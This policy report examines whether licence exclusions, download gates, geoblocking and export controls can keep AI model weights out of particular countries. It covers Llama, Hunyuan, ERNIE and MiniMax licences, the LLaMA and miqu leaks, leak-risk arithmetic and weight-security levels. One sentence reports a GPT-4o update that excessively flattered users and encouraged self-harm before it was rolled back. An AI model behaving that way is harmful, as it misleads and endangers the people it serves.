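# Can territorial distribution limits contain where powerful AI model weights end up?

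## Model weights, hosted access and what a territorial limit is

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) developers sometimes try to keep a model out of particular countries. They exclude those countries in a licence, refuse downloads or online service by location, check who owns a customer's company, or require a government permit before a model is exported. Each of these is a territorial limit, meaning a rule or technical barrier that makes the supply of a model depend on a place, a nationality or where a company is based.

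Developers and governments restrict access by ownership and nationality as well as by place. Since September 2025, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in a region it does not serve, such as China, The Decoder reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models.

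How much any of this can achieve depends on what a model physically is, and on who holds it.

### Weights as files

A trained language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training gradually adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts its training text well. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, uses the weights to perform many calculations on them, and converts the result into the next word or piece of a word. It then repeats the process. The program is fairly standard and often free, but the weights are expensive. Anthropic calls them "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability".

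Model weights are stored as ordinary files, which can be copied like any others. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. One copy on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, consists of 118 files. Ninety-six of them hold the weights, nearly all at about 17 gigabytes (GB) each, and the rest include a licence, a readme and some short scripts. Anyone who downloads the files to a suitable machine can run the model without any contact with Moonshot.

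The size is easy to work out. Take a model with a trillion parameters and store each one in 4 bits:

10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 GB

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, can transfer the whole model in a little over an hour. The model also fits on a portable drive.

KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral, a French developer, put a model of about a trillion parameters on Hugging Face in October 2026, along with a compressed 4-bit version. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, took up 594 GB, down from 1.03 terabytes for its predecessor, and attributed the saving to 4-bit storage. Files tend to be somewhat larger than the parameter count multiplied by the bits per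 parameter, because 4-bit formats include extra numbers for scaling and developers often keep parts of a model at higher precision. At one gigabit per second, 594 GB takes 79 minutes to transfer. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes of files, takes about three and a half hours. These are best cases, since few transfers use a line's full speed throughout, but even a line a tenth as fast would move Kimi K3 in a day and a half.

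File size helps contain the weights only while the developer has not released them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it limited the rate at which data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that a thief would need a long time and would probably trip an alarm. With an illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second, the 500 GB in the example would take 46 days to leak out. A cap like that works because Anthropic controls the only route out, which nobody does once the public can download the file.

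### Who holds the file

A model has open weights if its developer lets the public download them, with or without licence conditions. (Many people call such models "open source", which usually overstates their openness, since the training data and training code tend to stay private.) A model has closed weights if the developer keeps them on servers that it controls or has approved. People can still use a closed model through hosted access, which means using it over the internet without receiving the weights, either in an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between hosted models that people can reach only through an app, those with an API, and those that customers can also retrain for their own needs through the API.

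For a territorial limit, hosting a model differs from publishing its weights mostly in when the company decides who gets access. A host handles every request and can decide each time whether to allow it, while a company that publishes weights decides only once. A host can also monitor use, slow it down, cut off an account, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a company loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads.

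*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. It could stop offering the file, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded. Likewise, a developer that publishes a model's weights and later decides that some country should not have them cannot withdraw the copies already there.

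Many models are both open and hosted. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its API and also gives the weights away, as Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page shows. If Moonshot blocked a country from its API, people there could still download the weights or use another company that hosts the model.

### What a limit may try to stop

A territorial limit may aim to keep the weight file out of a territory, to stop people there from using the model, or to stop them from reproducing its abilities. Each of these three outcomes can occur without the others.

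When people have a model's weights but can't use them, the reason is mostly hardware. Kimi K3 barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300, a server with eight of that company's most powerful AI processors, and it needs at least 16 processors of Nvidia's B200 generation, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models. A student with a big enough drive can have the file but no way to run it. The central point of *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) is that a developer's release makes a model available, but its accessibility depends on money, equipment and skill.

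With hosted access, the weights file normally stays in a data centre in one country while people in another send questions to the model. A model's abilities can spread without the file moving or ordinary users being involved, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A local company may also build an equally good model independently, and no limit on the original model would prevent that.

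A territorial limit can block downloads of a model's weights without blocking use of the model, as Meta's Llama 3.2 shows. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, recorded that Hugging Face refused downloads of the image-reading versions from the European Union (EU), and that the licence gave no rights in them to people living or companies based there. The same clause exempted end users of products that included the model. Someone in Berlin could therefore use these versions in somebody else's app but could not get the weights through the official route.

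### Why anyone wants one

That exemption makes more sense if the aim is to keep Meta away from European law than if it is to keep a technology away from Europeans. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's own explanation was the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

A developer with this motive can succeed even if the barrier leaks badly. Suppose that someone carries a copy of the weights into Lyon and a thousand people there run it. The developer did not supply them and gave them no permission. If regulators and courts accept that this puts the developer outside the law's reach, the limit has done its job. (They may not accept it, and a great deal turns on how the particular law defines supply.)

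Denying a model to a rival requires much more. A disclaimer alone is not enough, because the limit has to keep both the weights and hosted access from the rival. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic said it was blocking Chinese-controlled companies to keep a US adversary from advancing in AI. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and already barred China in its terms of service, yet its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) conceded that companies from barred regions still used its services, partly through subsidiaries in other countries. One of Anthropic's concerns was that these companies would use distillation to speed up development of their own models. If they succeeded, the rival would gain much of what the limit was meant to withhold, even if the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

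The two motives do mix. In its announcement, Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as grounds for its regional bans, and a government may want to deny a rival access while the company carrying out its order mainly wants to avoid a fine. It still matters which purpose each limit serves, because a leak that is harmless to one can defeat the other.

### Measuring containment

Containment here means how far a limit keeps a model out of a territory, judged by delay, number of users, cost, and the quality of what gets through. When the aim is denial, treating the first leaked copy as proof of failure would hide real differences between limits, because nearly every limit on a digital good has failed by that standard.

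Delaying access matters because models soon become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, from 2025 data, that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. On those figures, a limit that keeps a closed model out of a country for six months is useful for that whole time. If the limit holds for three years, most of the benefit probably comes in the first year, because after that people there can download an open model that scores about as well. The lag is an average over benchmarks, though, and could be longer for the skill a government worries about.

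Taking a model down from a site such as Hugging Face can reduce the number of people who use it without ending its use entirely. Determined people can still find copies elsewhere, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Users are hard to count, and downloads, the usual substitute, are a poor measure because one company's machines may download the same file repeatedly, while a single copy on a server may answer thousands of people.

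A user who loses access to a model's API but can still get its weights faces very different costs. At early-2025 prices, Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at $256,000 or more, before servers and electricity. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Renting machines or using another company that hosts the model is much cheaper than buying the processors, so a price measured on the day a limit begins may soon be out of date.

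A model copy that gets past a territorial limit may also be less capable than the original. Compression lets a model run on cheaper equipment, sometimes with a loss of performance. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer but are less capable than R1. A copy that leaked last year lacks this year's improvements. By contrast, a customer who gets past a hosted service's account check normally gets the current model at full strength until the developer notices.

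Which of these measures matters most depends on the harm, so they do not add up to a single score. A limit that keeps out nine in ten users could be very successful against mass fraud but almost useless against a well-equipped military laboratory, which needs only one good copy and can afford the hardware.

The barriers range roughly from private licence terms to government controls. A licence exclusion grants no rights to people or companies of a named territory. A download gate, a check that users must pass on a model-sharing site before getting the weights, may back it up. Both apply to open weights, so how well they work depends on how fast copies spread, and the long experience with pirated software, films and games is some guide to that. For hosted models, developers use geoblocking, which refuses service to users who appear to be in a given place, and check who holds and pays for an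 account. Resellers and distillation can weaken both measures. Export controls are laws that require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or people, and their use on encryption software and AI chips provides older test cases. A government can go further and decide whether a developer may publish weights at all. Some AI laws also apply by territory. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on a model's provider, the party legally responsible for a model on the EU market, which gives some developers a reason to stay out of that market.

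## Licences that exclude a country or region

A licence exclusion is the easiest of these barriers to set up, because a developer only has to write a sentence or two. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) denies individuals "domiciled in" the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there the rights to use, copy, modify and pass on the weights of any multimodal model it covers, meaning one that handles images as well as text. The exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the model.

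### Whom Meta's clause covers

Meta has used the same wording since Llama 3.2 in September 2024, but its effect has changed with each release. Llama 3.2 included text-only models, which Europeans could use, as well as models that read images. When ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause affected Llama 3.3, Meta replied that the model was text only, so the clause did not apply. The first two Llama 4 models both read images, so the same clause shut EU developers out of the entire release. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* described the limitation as new, although the clause dated from Llama 3.2.

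The exclusion depends on domicile, not nationality. Domicile is roughly the place where someone has a settled home, though countries define it differently. The licence therefore lets an Italian who has moved to Toronto permanently use Llama 4, but not an American who has settled in Lisbon. An Italian who spends a term in Toronto probably keeps an Italian domicile, and so would have no rights in the model even while in Canada.

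Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* covers several cases involving companies. A US firm may have developers in its Paris office work with the models, because the firm itself holds the licence. If those developers work for a separate French subsidiary, they are not allowed to take part in developing or distributing anything with the models. Two people doing the same job in Paris could therefore have different rights, depending on which company employs them. A German carmaker's US subsidiary can use the models even though its parent cannot. Someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a non-EU company can use them for that job, but not for a hobby project.

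Meta also lets non-EU companies sell products containing the models to Europeans, but a French company cannot use the same weights to build a competing product.

Some cases remain unclear. A public university in Bologna is neither an individual nor, in ordinary speech, a company, but most of its researchers are individuals who live in the EU. A French start-up that uses Llama 4 through a US cloud company's API might count as an end user of that service, or as a developer who needs the licence. Meta invites researchers, academic institutions and others who are unsure about their use to write in, and promises to consider requests case by case.

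Meta has explained the exclusion only in general terms. The Decoder reported that for Llama 4 it cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, similar to its 2024 complaint about an unpredictable regulatory environment. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the earlier exclusion to concerns about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In either case, a US firm that sells an app to Europeans has to deal with European regulators itself. Whether the AI Act allows Meta to leave this to other firms is a separate question.

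### Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax

The Chinese company Tencent excludes places rather than people in its licence for the image model HunyuanImage 3.0. The licence grants rights "for the Territory only", which it defines as the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Licensees must not use, copy, modify, distribute or display the model outside that territory, and use outside it is the first item in the list of prohibited uses. Tencent had already put the same exclusion at the top of its January 2025 licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects (Tencent, 2025).

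Applied to the same cases, the two approaches give quite different answers:

| Who wants to use the model | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian citizen settled in Canada, at home | Yes | Yes |
| US firm's own staff in its Paris office | Yes | No |
| French subsidiary of a US firm, in Paris | No | No |
| French firm's engineers on a project in New York | No | Yes |
| US subsidiary of a French firm, in New York | Yes | Yes |
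| French customer of a US product containing the model | Yes | No |

Tencent's limit also covers the model's outputs. An advertising agency in Chicago may make a picture with HunyuanImage 3.0 but may not show it in London. Tencent claims no rights in the pictures people generate, so it could probably object only under the contract. The licence also counts a model as a derivative of Hunyuan if someone trained it on Hunyuan's outputs to perform similarly, so on paper the territorial limit applies to distilled copies too.

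Baidu, another Chinese developer, used similar terms for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a language model it released on 5 November 2026. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, a ZDNet Korea article, reported that Baidu excluded South Korea, the EU and the UK from the permitted territory. Clause 5.3 of the licence prohibits using, modifying, distributing or displaying the model, its derivatives or their outputs outside that territory. Baidu's announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), promotes the model as "an open starting point for further training".

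The exclusion did not keep Koreans away from Baidu's technology for long. On 24 November, 19 days later, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no territorial limit. According to ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), the model has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion for each token, the same figures that Baidu gives for the restricted model. Tencent also dropped an exclusion in 2026. Its licence for a preview of Hy3 excluded South Korea in April, but it released the finished version under Apache 2.0 in July, 김 reported. Tencent was therefore probably not trying to deny Korea the technology.

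快科技's *韩国网友不满：中国开源AI大模型不能授权给韩国人用* (2026), a user-uploaded news item, said on 1 December that Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent had all just released models that excluded South Korea. The only Tencent model 김 names is the April preview. 快科技 attributed the exclusions to excessive regulation in South Korea. But Kim Hyun-ju, a division head at South Korea's AI and software industry association, told 김 that it was hard to be sure of the intent because the companies had not explained the exclusions. Kim Hyun-ju was more troubled that the terms had become unpredictable, since one company's conditions could change from model to model within weeks.

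MiniMax, also Chinese, has excluded the United States as well. The licence for H3, a video model whose weights came out in August 2026, lists the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US as "Excluded Territories", as quoted in Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. MiniMax excluded the same four territories from H3-Image in November, according to 김.

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* says that rules on likenesses, copyright and content safety are still changing in all four places, and that the company cannot control compliance once other people run and modify the weights. It also gives a more specific reason for excluding the US, an ongoing copyright case. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing MiniMax over its use of their films and characters, and a US court refused to dismiss the suit in May, according to 박's *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*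 (2026). CBINEWS's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026) called the US exclusion a defensive legal step with no geopolitical purpose.

### What using a model without permission means in law

Meta has not given people in Lyon permission to run Llama 4 at home, but someone who does so has arguably broken no promise to Meta. They need permission only if Meta owns a legal right in the weights, most likely copyright. In that case, copying the files without permission is infringement, and Meta can sue people who never agreed to its terms. Otherwise, Meta has to rely on contract, which binds only those who accepted the terms.

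Tencent's licence grants no rights outside its territory and also makes licensees promise not to use the model there. Under its terms, anyone who uses the model has accepted the agreement, although courts differ on when use alone is enough. But the licence also states at the top that the agreement does not apply in the EU. If so, a user in Munich who downloads the model has promised nothing, and Tencent would have to sue for infringement rather than breach of contract. The clause that sends all disputes to Hong Kong courts would presumably not apply to that user either.

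Copyright infringement is usually a more useful claim than breach of contract. To recover much money for breach, a company normally has to show a loss, which is hard when it gives the product away. A court can also more readily order the user to stop if it finds infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that ignoring the conditions of a free software licence can be infringement, so a claim does not fail just because the company charged nothing.

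But copyright may not cover weights. It protects original human expression, whereas a training program sets the numbers in a weight file automatically. Under US law, money and effort do not make up for this. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. Developers can answer that people choose the training data, the design and the settings, and that copyright covers compiled software even though a machine produces the final file. The software comparison is weaker than it looks, because compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote and a weight file is not.

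The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but generally only makers from the EU can hold it. Even if a weight file counted as a database, which is doubtful, Meta and Tencent would struggle to claim this right in the region they exclude. Trade secret law helps a company that keeps its weights closed, but is of little use once the company has put the file on a public website.

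Only the owner of the right, or the other party to the contract, can bring these claims, so European regulators cannot enforce Meta's exclusion for it. But if a business has promised its customers or investors that it holds all the rights in its product, a missing licence breaks that promise even if Meta never acts.

It is hard to predict how a court would treat a territorial clause. Meta provides an email address for reporting "unlicensed uses of Llama". 김 warns Korean companies about the new terms and mentions no lawsuit or takedown over them, but the article appeared less than a month after Baidu's release.

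Websites can also act on a licence without a court order. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff publicly cited section 4 of the underlying project's licence. A developer could ask a site to remove a modified copy of its model on similar grounds, although these removals did not concern territory.

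### Who follows the terms

A commenter on MiniMax's licence page predicted that "only companies will comply", arguing that nothing stopped other people from downloading the file. This view of such clauses is common and plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. CBINEWS reported that some users could no longer download H3 normally, so the licence may not have been the only obstacle.

The largest-scale figures cover all restrictive licence terms, not just territorial ones. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of cases where a model was built into an application, the developers removed restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a permissive licence. A programmer in Germany could therefore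 find an application on GitHub, see its permissive licence and never learn that the model inside came with a territorial exclusion. The rate for territorial clauses alone could be higher or lower, and public projects, many of them by volunteers, are a poor guide to what companies do in private.

Large organisations are careless with licence paperwork too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 uploads that prominent organisations on Hugging Face had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven, or 1.5%, included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Meta's 133 uploads or Google's 116 included the licence text. Leaving out a text file is far less risky than building a product on a model without permission, so these companies may well respect an exclusion they know about. But if they pass on a model without its licence text, people further down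 the chain may not learn that an exclusion exists.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that companies may not know which AI models they use. 김 cites a report by Choi Sung-jin of Hanyang University, who counted 1,845 new generative language models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3% of them on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Yet none of the 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies surveyed for Choi's study reported using a Chinese AI service. Some may have taken "service" to mean an app rather than a model inside another product, and the two samples may not overlap. Still, a company that does not know which model its supplier used cannot check whether the licence excludes its country.

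Most of those Korean developers were not ignoring an exclusion. They had built 46.8% of the new models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and only 2.5% on all other Chinese models combined. These figures don't show whether exclusions deterred anyone from using Tencent's models or whether developers just preferred Qwen, which comes in many sizes and has good tools.

Some individuals also pay attention to the terms. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, writing as an EU resident, was unsure whether they could use Tencent's video model or post the results on YouTube, and passed on a rumour that a well-known video maker had taken down a video made with it because of the licence. On MiniMax's page, a hobbyist asked what someone without a company should enter in the application form's required "Company Name" field. People who ask such questions are more careful than most, and many others presumably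 downloaded the models and said nothing.

Meta's answers about affiliates, overseas offices and staff living abroad address the kind of questions that lawyers at multinational companies raise. Those companies have assets to lose, and their customers ask about rights. But a ten-person start-up seeking investment may also have to prove its rights, and a large firm may not notice what a contractor has installed. Having a legal department probably matters less than how much a business stands to lose and whether it knows which model it is running. Kim Hyun-ju proposes that organisations buying AI systems should have the contract name the underlying model and its licence, which would help them know what they are running.

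### Avoiding liability

Developers can reply that this leakage matters little because they wrote the clauses to limit their own legal exposure. MiniMax's behaviour supports this. It offers H3 through its API worldwide, including in all four excluded territories, saying that it can apply its own safeguards to API use. It also invites organisations in those territories to apply for a licence to the weights, and describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". Officially, MiniMax reviews each applicant's plans and safeguards, but Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, told one user that applying would bring access automatically.

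Comfy, whose software many people use to run image and video models, also offers licences for commercial use of H3 on a customer's own hardware. Its *MiniMax commercial licensing* describes these licences as available globally and adds that the open weights "let anyone download the models and start creating". If the licences do cover the excluded territories, a business there can buy permission to use H3 commercially.

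An application form may be useful to MiniMax even if MiniMax turns nobody away. Each applicant identifies itself and promises to follow local rules, and MiniMax can point to that promise if something goes wrong. Anyone who skips the form acts without permission, so MiniMax can argue that it never supplied them.

It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. MiniMax excluded the US but put the H3 weights on Hugging Face, a US company's website, and Shinku asked how that was supposed to work. A court might be sceptical for the same reason. The exclusion also doesn't shield MiniMax from liability over the API, which it still sells to US customers, or from the studios' claim that it trained on their films without permission. At best, the exclusion avoids adding one more source of liability to a dispute that was already under way.

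## How weights spread after release and leak before it

A licence exclusion does not by itself stop a download, so Meta also put a download gate in front of the files. On the *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* page on Hugging Face, visitors must log in, share contact details and accept the licence before getting the weights. Visitors from the EU also saw the notice Durner recorded, which refused them the download.

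The regional restriction on Llama 3.2's multimodal models did turn people away. In *Question about llama models and restrictions*, Fer asked the organisers of the KDD Cup, a data science contest, whether Europeans could take part, since the contest required Llama 3.2 models and a notice described the multimodal ones as unavailable in their region. In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, molbal asked Meta to make the vision models available to EU residents.

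The licence depends on domicile or main office, while the gate's notice refers to where the download takes place. A US firm's engineer in Paris would therefore see the notice even though the licence covers them, and a French firm's engineer in New York would not see it even though the licence excludes them.

### Copies without a gate

Meta's licence lets licensees pass on Llama 3.2, modified or not, if they include the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Neither the licence nor Hugging Face requires them to check where the next recipient lives. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that modified versions and direct copies of a gated model need not keep its access restrictions. An American company that reposts the weights openly may therefore break no rule, even though a European who downloads them from it has no licence.

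Copies appeared almost immediately. Unsloth AI reposted one of the restricted models as *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct*, with files dating from about the time of the release in September 2024. When a user on the Hugging Face forum could not get a Llama model, someone replied that EU residents would be rejected and that the content of ungated copies was "basically the same". Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, offered both sizes of the vision model by mid-November, seven weeks after release.

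Download counts on Hugging Face give a rough idea of the scale. In December 2024, Meta's gated page for the 11-billion-parameter chat version showed 2.82 million downloads, probably for one month. In April 2026, another organisation's compressed copy of that version showed about 16,000, and its copy of the 90-billion-parameter version showed 295. Compressed copies of the same two versions from Red Hat, a US software company, had 2,230 and 7,440 downloads respectively in March 2026. The counts for the copies are too recent to compare fairly with Meta's 2024 figure, because interest in the model had faded by then. Meta's page for the basic 11-billion-parameter version was down to 9,604 downloads a month by August 2026.

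The largest download count comes from Ollama, not Hugging Face. By June 2026, Ollama showed a figure of 4.7 million for the model. The figure had no label, but it was presumably the number of "pulls", Ollama's word for downloads, which had been 4,861 soon after Ollama added the model. None of these counters separates European downloads from the rest. If one pull in twenty came from the EU, that would be 235,000 pulls, although one person can pull a model many times.

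People also retrain models for their own purposes, a process called fine-tuning, and publish the results. In December 2024 QuietImpostor, in *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Only*, was one of 62 fine-tuned versions that Hugging Face counted for the 11-billion-parameter chat model. The count had apparently reached 160 by July 2026. It doesn't show how many of them have a gate, and it misses any whose makers did not declare what they started from. Cannae-AI's *MedicalLlama3.2-11B-IT*, trained further on radiology images, has an Apache 2.0 label, which could lead a hospital developer in Munich to miss Meta's exclusion. (Few people are likely to have made this particular mistake, since the model had four downloads in a month.)

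Meta's gate therefore delayed Europeans who were willing to use an unlicensed copy by days or weeks, and the copies they got were not much worse. It may have had more effect on people who gave up at the first refusal and on companies that need to prove they have the right to use the model, but there is no count of either group. The gate also gives Meta evidence that it tried to keep the model out of the EU.

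### Taking copies down

A developer that wanted stronger containment could ask websites to remove the copies, but it would have many to find. Most model releases on Hugging Face are versions of somebody else's model. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) studied 15,287 releases of language models and found that about 69% were compressed versions and about 30% were fine-tuned ones. People also modify these versions further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

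The best evidence on whether released weights stay available comes from models that websites have reasons to remove. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 with their safety training stripped out. People also uploaded 8,164 compressed versions of these models. Removing an original does not remove these copies, some of which are on other websites.

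Image models show a similar pattern. *Monet* (2026) examined an archive created to preserve models after hosting sites removed them. The archive's links to Hugging Face led to 3,820 copied files in 942 collections, uploaded by just 424 accounts.

Judging by the same figures, a website could do more if it tried. Three uploaders produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, so suspending their accounts would remove about half of the copies from Hugging Face. Other people could upload the files again, but a model that few people care about may become hard to find. Removing copies to enforce a territorial limit is harder to justify. A copy that is unlicensed in Lyon is legal in Chicago, so deleting it worldwide would take it from people who are entitled to it. The site could instead put a gate on every copy, but it would then have to recognise modified versions.

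### Two leaks from approved holders

Some developers release weights only to people they approve. Meta tried this with LLaMA, its first Llama model, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil society groups could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided on each application individually.

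On 3 March, one week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on an anonymous message board. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another. A developer therefore has no central copy to take down, and the file becomes easier to get as more people download it.

Meta continued to approve researchers for access and defended its release strategy. It also sent copyright notices, and GitHub took down a program that downloaded the weights. The removal didn't settle whether copyright covers weights or stop the model from spreading. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download. The leak may have influenced that decision, but demand from researchers and competition with OpenAI were also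 good reasons for it.

The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only as a hosted model. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model in compressed, watermarked form. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 and finished the main part of the training on the day it released Mistral 7B in September 2023. The weights therefore stayed private for at most four months after that.

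Mensch suggested on the file's Hugging Face page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove it. That was probably sensible, since people had already copied the model and Mistral had better ones on the way. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or the output, can help a developer trace a leaked copy. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* suggests putting a different one in every download. This might deter an approved holder who fears being identified, but it can't recover a leaked file.

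RAND, a US research institute, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that n organisations hold a model's weights and that each leaks them in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. Each keeps the file safe with probability 1 − p, so all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

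P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 1% with 10 holders, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. With 100 holders, it rises to 26% over three years.

An estimate that each recipient has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking the weights may be far too low for research releases. If 1,000 researchers had held LLaMA from the first day, that estimate would imply only about a 2% chance of a leak in the first week. For that chance to reach 50%, the yearly figure would have to be about 3.5%. This calculation is rough, because the 1,000 is invented, a single leak is weak evidence of a rate, and people are probably most tempted to share a model when it is new. Still, LLaMA's leak is evidence against a plan that depends on thousands of people each being 99.9% reliable.

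The assumption that holders leak independently is also doubtful, because the same developer vets them all and many run the same software. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the vetting is good and nobody leaks, and a 10% chance that it is poor and each holder leaks with probability 1%. The average for each holder is still 0.1%. With 1,000 holders, a leak is almost certain if the vetting is poor, so the overall chance of a leak is about 10%, compared with 63% if holders leaked independently. With 10 holders, the chance is about 1% either way.

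Other links between holders raise the risk. Someone who leaks a file held by a thousand people can expect to go unnoticed, whereas each of ten holders knows the developer could soon work out who leaked it, so p itself may rise with n. A developer that expands from ten holders to a thousand will probably also have to accept some less careful ones. And an attacker looks for the holder with the weakest security rather than choosing one at random.

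One public leak is enough to make the weights available to everyone, because each further copy costs almost nothing. If 999 of 1,000 holders protect the file and the last one posts it, the other 999 have only delayed its spread. Smuggled AI chips are different because each chip can be in only one place. Private theft also differs from a public leak, because a government that steals weights has every reason to keep them to itself, so its rivals and the general public may gain nothing.

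### Protecting closed weights

A developer that never publishes its weights still has to keep them on machines that answer users' questions all day. It can encrypt the files on disk and while they travel between machines, but a processor normally has to decrypt the numbers to calculate with them. RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people reach them, narrowing the connections through which data can leave, and planning for dishonest employees. RAND also defined five security levels, according to the attacker that a system could probably stop:

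| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, on their top priorities | $1 billion |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) relates two of these levels to existing US government standards. SL3 includes roughly the measures that the government expects of contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information. Many organisations already meet that standard. SL4 includes the measures for "high-impact" systems, where a breach could do severe damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against top-tier attackers, the goal of SL5, one of the hardest problems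 in AI security.

Developers' security commitments are easier to find out about than the security they have achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitment. When Anthropic introduced the limits on outgoing data described earlier, in May 2025, it said its new protections were meant to stop non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated ones.

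*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' written plans. One company promised controls that would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually state-level actors", but only if its models turned out to have certain dangerous abilities. The company had no quantitative security targets, so it scored 0% in that category. A company's actual security can be better or worse than its written plan suggests.

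### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no confirmed, public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. LLaMA and miqu leaked through people who had been given access, not through break-ins. The lack of confirmed cases is encouraging but weak evidence, because a spy agency would not announce a theft and the victim might never notice it.

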